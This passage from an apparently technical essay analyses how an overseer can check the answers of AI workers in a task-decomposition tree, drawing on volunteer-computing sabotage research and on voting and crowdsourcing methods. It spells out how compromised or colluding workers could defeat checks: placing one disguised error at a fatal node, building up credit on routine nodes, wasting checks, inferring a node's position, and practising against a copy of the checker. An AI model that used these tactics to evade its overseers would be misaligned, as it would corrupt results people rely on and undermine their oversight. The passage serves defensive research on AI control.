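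In the earlier example, 0.05% of the workers were compromised and could choose their node, so the root failed 39% of the time. Uniform checking reduces this only to 37%. Five independent checks on each fatal node reduce it to about 0.02%, but a blind spot shared by the checkers raises it to 9.5%, or to 30% if the error is also disguised. Even with 80% detection, checkers that share a blind spot can keep root failure at 1% only if at most one worker in 20,000 is compromised. Without checks, the limit was one in 100,000.

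Repeated audits can make up for sparse checks if the fault stays in place. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and notices 80% of the deficiencies in them. The chance of catching a particular deficiency is 32% in one audit and 69% over three. But a tree's root answer may be in use long before a third audit. The book also recommends inspecting the controls where deficiencies are most likely. With an adversary, that likelihood depends on where the auditor looks, so it is better to choose nodes by how much harm an error there would cause.

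The last row of the table is the hardest to improve. Even if the overseer sets aside 20 of the 100 checks for the 980 nodes not on the map, an error at an unmapped fatal node survives 98.4% of the time. Keeping the adversary from learning which fatal nodes are unmapped helps more. If the map omits one of the 20 fatal nodes and the adversary attacks one of the 20 at random, the attack succeeds about 5% of the time, which is still about 150 times the 0.03% success rate with a complete map. The fatal nodes also change with the correct answers, so the overseer needs a new map for each task.

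More checks can even make results worse when rejected answers lead to new attempts. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) have one model write an answer and several others vote on it, starting again if too few approve. On a mathematics problem chosen to make the model err, requiring four approvals from six checkers reduced wrong answers from 62% to 15.6%. They prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially with cost if some good answer has a higher approval rate than every bad one. They also say nobody can fully guarantee this condition when the number of possible answers is huge.

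Disguised errors break that condition. Suppose each checker approves a good answer 73% of the time, as in their mathematics test, but approves a disguised wrong answer 90% of the time. If 1% of the attempts are disguised wrong answers and ten checkers must all approve, about 8% of the accepted answers are wrong. With twenty checkers, about 40% are wrong, because each added checker rejects a larger share of the good answers than of the disguised wrong ones.

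### Sabotage in volunteer computing

Designers of volunteer computing had to deal with placed errors long before language models existed. Projects such as SETI@home sent pieces of a large computation to strangers' home computers, and some of those strangers returned false results. Sarmenta pointed out in *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* that checksums catch random faults but not saboteurs, who can disassemble the program and work out how to produce a valid checksum for a false result.

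He analysed spot-checking, in which the project redoes a share q of the results itself. If it catches a worker cheating, it discards everything that worker has submitted and blacklists the worker. A saboteur who falsifies a share s of n results escapes detection with probability (1 − qs)ⁿ. The saboteur gets the most false results accepted when s is close to 1/(qn). With 10% of results checked and 50 tasks per worker, this is one result in five. If 5% of the workers are saboteurs, about 0.4% of accepted results are then false.

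This result depends on blacklisting. If saboteurs can leave after ten tasks and return under a new name, Sarmenta's bound rises to 5%, which is no better than having no checks.

Voting and spot-checking work better together. Sarmenta simulated batches of 10,000 tasks in which 20% of workers were saboteurs. He estimated that reducing the error rate to one in a million would take more than 32 times the original work with voting alone, but only about three times with voting combined with spot-checking, where workers gain credibility as they pass more checks.

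These figures assume that saboteurs try to falsify as many results as possible and that every result matters equally. A saboteur in a decomposition tree may need only one false answer. With 10% of answers checked, that answer goes undetected 90% of the time. If the tree gives credit for passing checks, the saboteur can first build up credit on routine nodes.

Sarmenta's tasks were also independent, whereas the nodes of a tree depend on the answers below them. A checker that redoes the combining step at Cause in the bus-lane tree, using the answers Cause received, will therefore get the same result even though Roadworks was wrong. Krings, Roch and Jafar (2005), in *Certification of Large Distributed Computations with Task Dependencies in Hostile Environments*, call a falsified task like Roadworks an initiator if it depends on no other falsified task. A checker has to reach the initiator to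 find anything wrong.

One way to check for errors is to pick a task at random and redo it, along with everything below it, on reliable machines. If at least a fraction q of the tasks is false, the probability that N repetitions all miss the problem is at most (1 − q)ᴺ. Roch and Varrette (2007), in *Probabilistic Certification of Divide & Conquer Algorithms on Global Computing Platforms*, calculate that 298 repetitions are enough to detect a 1% falsification rate with 95% probability. This number does not depend on the total number of tasks.

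Repetitions add little work in a tree because most nodes are near the bottom and have little below them, although redoing everything below the root means redoing the whole tree. Roch and Varrette prove that the average number of tasks per repetition is at most about the height of the tree. For a binary tree with 20 layers and about a million nodes, 298 repetitions require around 6,000 tasks, or 0.6% of the original work.

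The method assumes nothing about where the errors are, but it does assume there are many, which Krings and colleagues call the "massive attack hypothesis". In the same million-node tree, 298 repetitions have only a 0.6% chance of finding a single false answer at the bottom and a 0.03% chance of finding a single false combining step at the root. The method also relies on each task having one reproducible answer, which most questions for language models lack.

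### Random assignment and hidden positions

Sampling can't reliably find one placed error, so the remaining remedies are meant to make such an error harder to place or less harmful. Random assignment makes it harder to place, and in the 1,000-node tree it lowers the failure rate due to compromised workers from 39% back to 1%.

The overseer also has to hide each node's position in the tree. Otherwise, a compromised worker randomly assigned to a node where an error would do no harm could recognise this and decline the task or wait for one where an error would do more damage. The overseer should hide the schedule of checks too. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends some random audits so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

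Workers who know less about the purpose of a question tend to make more honest errors, and random assignment prevents the overseer from giving difficult nodes to specialists. If these two effects raised the rate of honest errors from zero to 0.5%, the 20 fatal nodes would make the root fail about 9.5% of the time even without an adversary, which would cancel a good part of the benefit.

Random assignment fails if the wording of a question reveals its role in the tree. It also doesn't help when one compromised model answers every node, or when a poisoned document reaches the targeted node regardless of who is assigned to it.

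### Unlike workers

Redundancy helps only to the extent that workers fail separately. In Belenkiy and colleagues' scheme, the boss gives the same job to m randomly chosen contractors and checks the answer only if they disagree. If a share g of all contractors collude, they fill the whole group with probability gᵐ. With 10% colluders and groups of three, that probability is one in a thousand. If every contractor is a copy of the same compromised model, g is 1 and making the group larger doesn't help.

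Besides requiring extra work, this scheme lets colluders waste the boss's checks. When several of them land in the same group, one can give a wrong answer and force a check while the others answer correctly and collect their pay. Larger groups make this easier because they are more likely to contain at least one colluder. An overseer that uses disagreement to direct its checks should therefore reserve some for the fatal nodes.

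Redundancy can still work when a large minority of workers collude, if the workers answer many of the same questions. Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, consider n workers who answer yes-or-no questions. At least n/2 + 2 of them each have a fixed error rate below one half and err independently of the others. The rest are adversaries, who can answer in any way and coordinate perfectly. With 100 workers, up to 48 can be adversaries.

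Their algorithm estimates each worker's error rate without knowing any correct answers. Two ordinary workers with error rates a and b agree with probability

1 − a − b + 2ab

so workers who err 10% and 20% of the time agree on 74% of questions. Any three ordinary workers give three such equations for three unknown error rates. The algorithm doesn't know in advance which workers are ordinary, but if there are at least n/2 + 2 of them, only one set of error rates fits all the agreement rates. If exactly half are ordinary, two solutions can fit equally well, with the reliable and unreliable halves swapped.

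The algorithm estimates average error rates, however, and a placed error barely changes an average. An adversary who gives 1,000 answers and gets only the one that matters wrong will look like the best worker in the group. Kleindessner and Awasthi adapt a standard weighting that gives a worker with error rate ε a weight of ln((1 − ε)/ε). The adversary's weight is 6.9 and a worker who errs 10% of the time has a weight of 2.2, so the adversary can outvote three such workers. Kleindessner and Awasthi also suggest a weight of 1 − 2ε, which is safer here because no worker's vote can count for more than 1.

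So the method can identify workers who are often wrong, even when they collude, but not one who errs only at a fatal node. It also needs many workers to answer the same questions, with answers simple enough to compare.

### Trusted combining steps

A wrong answer at the root's combining step always makes the tree's final answer wrong, so the overseer should secure this step first. When the rule is as simple as "yes if both answers are yes", a program can apply it. Otherwise a trusted person or a well-tested model has to combine the answers.

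In the ten-layer majority-of-three tree, securing the top three layers requires trusted workers at 13 of the 29,524 steps. This raises the number of false combining steps an adversary needs to decide the result from one to eight, assuming that honest workers agree. Securing the same layers helps much less in a tree where every answer is necessary, because trusted workers also pass on a false answer from a lower layer.

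Choosing which steps to secure can be hard. In *Internet Computing of Tasks with Dependencies using Unreliable Workers*, Gao and Malewicz consider a reliable server that can do some tasks while unreliable workers do the rest. One wrong task corrupts every task that depends on it. Even when errors are random, finding the division of work that maximises the expected number of correct results by a deadline is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. A division that is best on average could still assign a fatal node to an unreliable worker, where an adversary could place an error.

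### Spreading an error so that sampling finds it

Random checks fail against a placed error because it occupies only one node. An encoding can change this by forcing an adversary to corrupt many places at once to alter the result.

Roch and Varrette do this for multiplying a vector by a matrix. Suppose the correct result has 1,000 entries. The reliable machine first encodes the matrix with an error-correcting code, so that unreliable workers compute 1,500 entries instead. With the code they describe, the reliable machine can recover the correct result even if up to 250 of these are wrong, wherever they are. An adversary therefore has to falsify more than 250 entries, over a sixth of the total, to affect the recovered result. Checking 17 random entries will detect that many errors with 95% probability.

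The method requires 50% more work from the unreliable workers, plus the encoding and decoding. The reliable machine can reuse an encoded matrix for many vectors, so the matrix doesn't have to be encoded again for each one. The method works because matrix multiplication preserves the structure of the code, so a false entry in the result conflicts with the other entries.

Probabilistically checkable proofs extend this idea to any formal proof. The PCP theorem, proved in the early 1990s, shows that proofs can be rewritten so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits. The rewritten proof is longer, but only by a polynomial factor. The checker always accepts a properly written proof of a true statement. If the statement is false, any supposed proof fails at least half of the possible checks, so an adversary can't hide the flaw in one place. After 20 independent checks,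 the chance of accepting such a proof is below one in a million.

The theorem applies only to claims that a program could verify if it had the whole proof. For the bus-lane tree, a proof could show that the root answer follows from the four answers at the bottom, but not that the worker at Roadworks read the register correctly or that the traffic cameras were in sensible places. No known encoding would make a bad judgement about an experiment conflict with a large share of the other sentences in a report.

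### Are worst-case demands too strict?

Real systems may be unable to meet these demands. An overseer rarely has a complete map of the fatal nodes or five checkers with unrelated blind spots, and real adversaries rarely know the whole tree. Researchers often assume a weaker adversary for reasons like these. In *Dealing with undependable workers in decentralized network supercomputing*, for example, the adversary can make processors crash or return false results with certain probabilities, but only within set limits. Weaker demands are reasonable if the overseer has evidence that such limits hold in its own system.

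The adversary's knowledge determines h, the probability that an attack hits a fatal node. This probability ranges from φ, which is 2% in the 1,000-node tree, for an adversary who knows nothing, to 1 for one who knows everything. If compromised workers can narrow the 20 fatal nodes down to 100 candidates, h is 20%. Keeping root failure at 1% without checks then requires a compromise rate of at most one in 20,000, compared with one in 100,000 when h is 1. An overseer could estimate h by giving testers exactly what a worker sees and asking them to pick out the fatal nodes, but the estimate would be too low if the real adversary was better at this than the testers.

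Limits on access can help even more. Suppose the only threat is poisoned documents, and only 50 of the 1,000 nodes read outside text. The overseer can then use its 100 checks to inspect each of those nodes twice. If each check independently catches 80% of errors, an error survives both only 4% of the time. The overseer doesn't need to know which nodes are fatal. This works only if the text can't steer workers at other nodes through the answers it corrupts. At some nodes, a program could enforce this by passing on only a number or a yes or no.

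An adversary's chance of success also grows with the number of attempts. If an error survives checking 0.03% of the time, an adversary with 100 independent attempts succeeds about 3% of the time. If it survives 17% of the time, ten attempts succeed 84% of the time. An overseer can limit attempts by investigating after the first detected error instead of asking the worker to try again. But an adversary with a copy of the checker can practise on it without being detected, so the overseer would also have to keep the checker secret.

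How long an adversary has matters in the same way. *Timely inspection and deterrence* adds a "critical time" to inspection games, the longest an inspector can take to discover a violation and still meet the purpose of the agreement. For a decomposition tree, this is the time until someone acts on the root answer in a way they can't undo. If the town can remove its bus lane next year, a false report will do limited damage before a later audit exposes it. If uniform checks have an 8% chance of catching a persistent saboteur on each task, they have a 57% chance of catching it within ten tasks. That may be enough when each wrong answer does little harm, but not when the first one can do all the damage.
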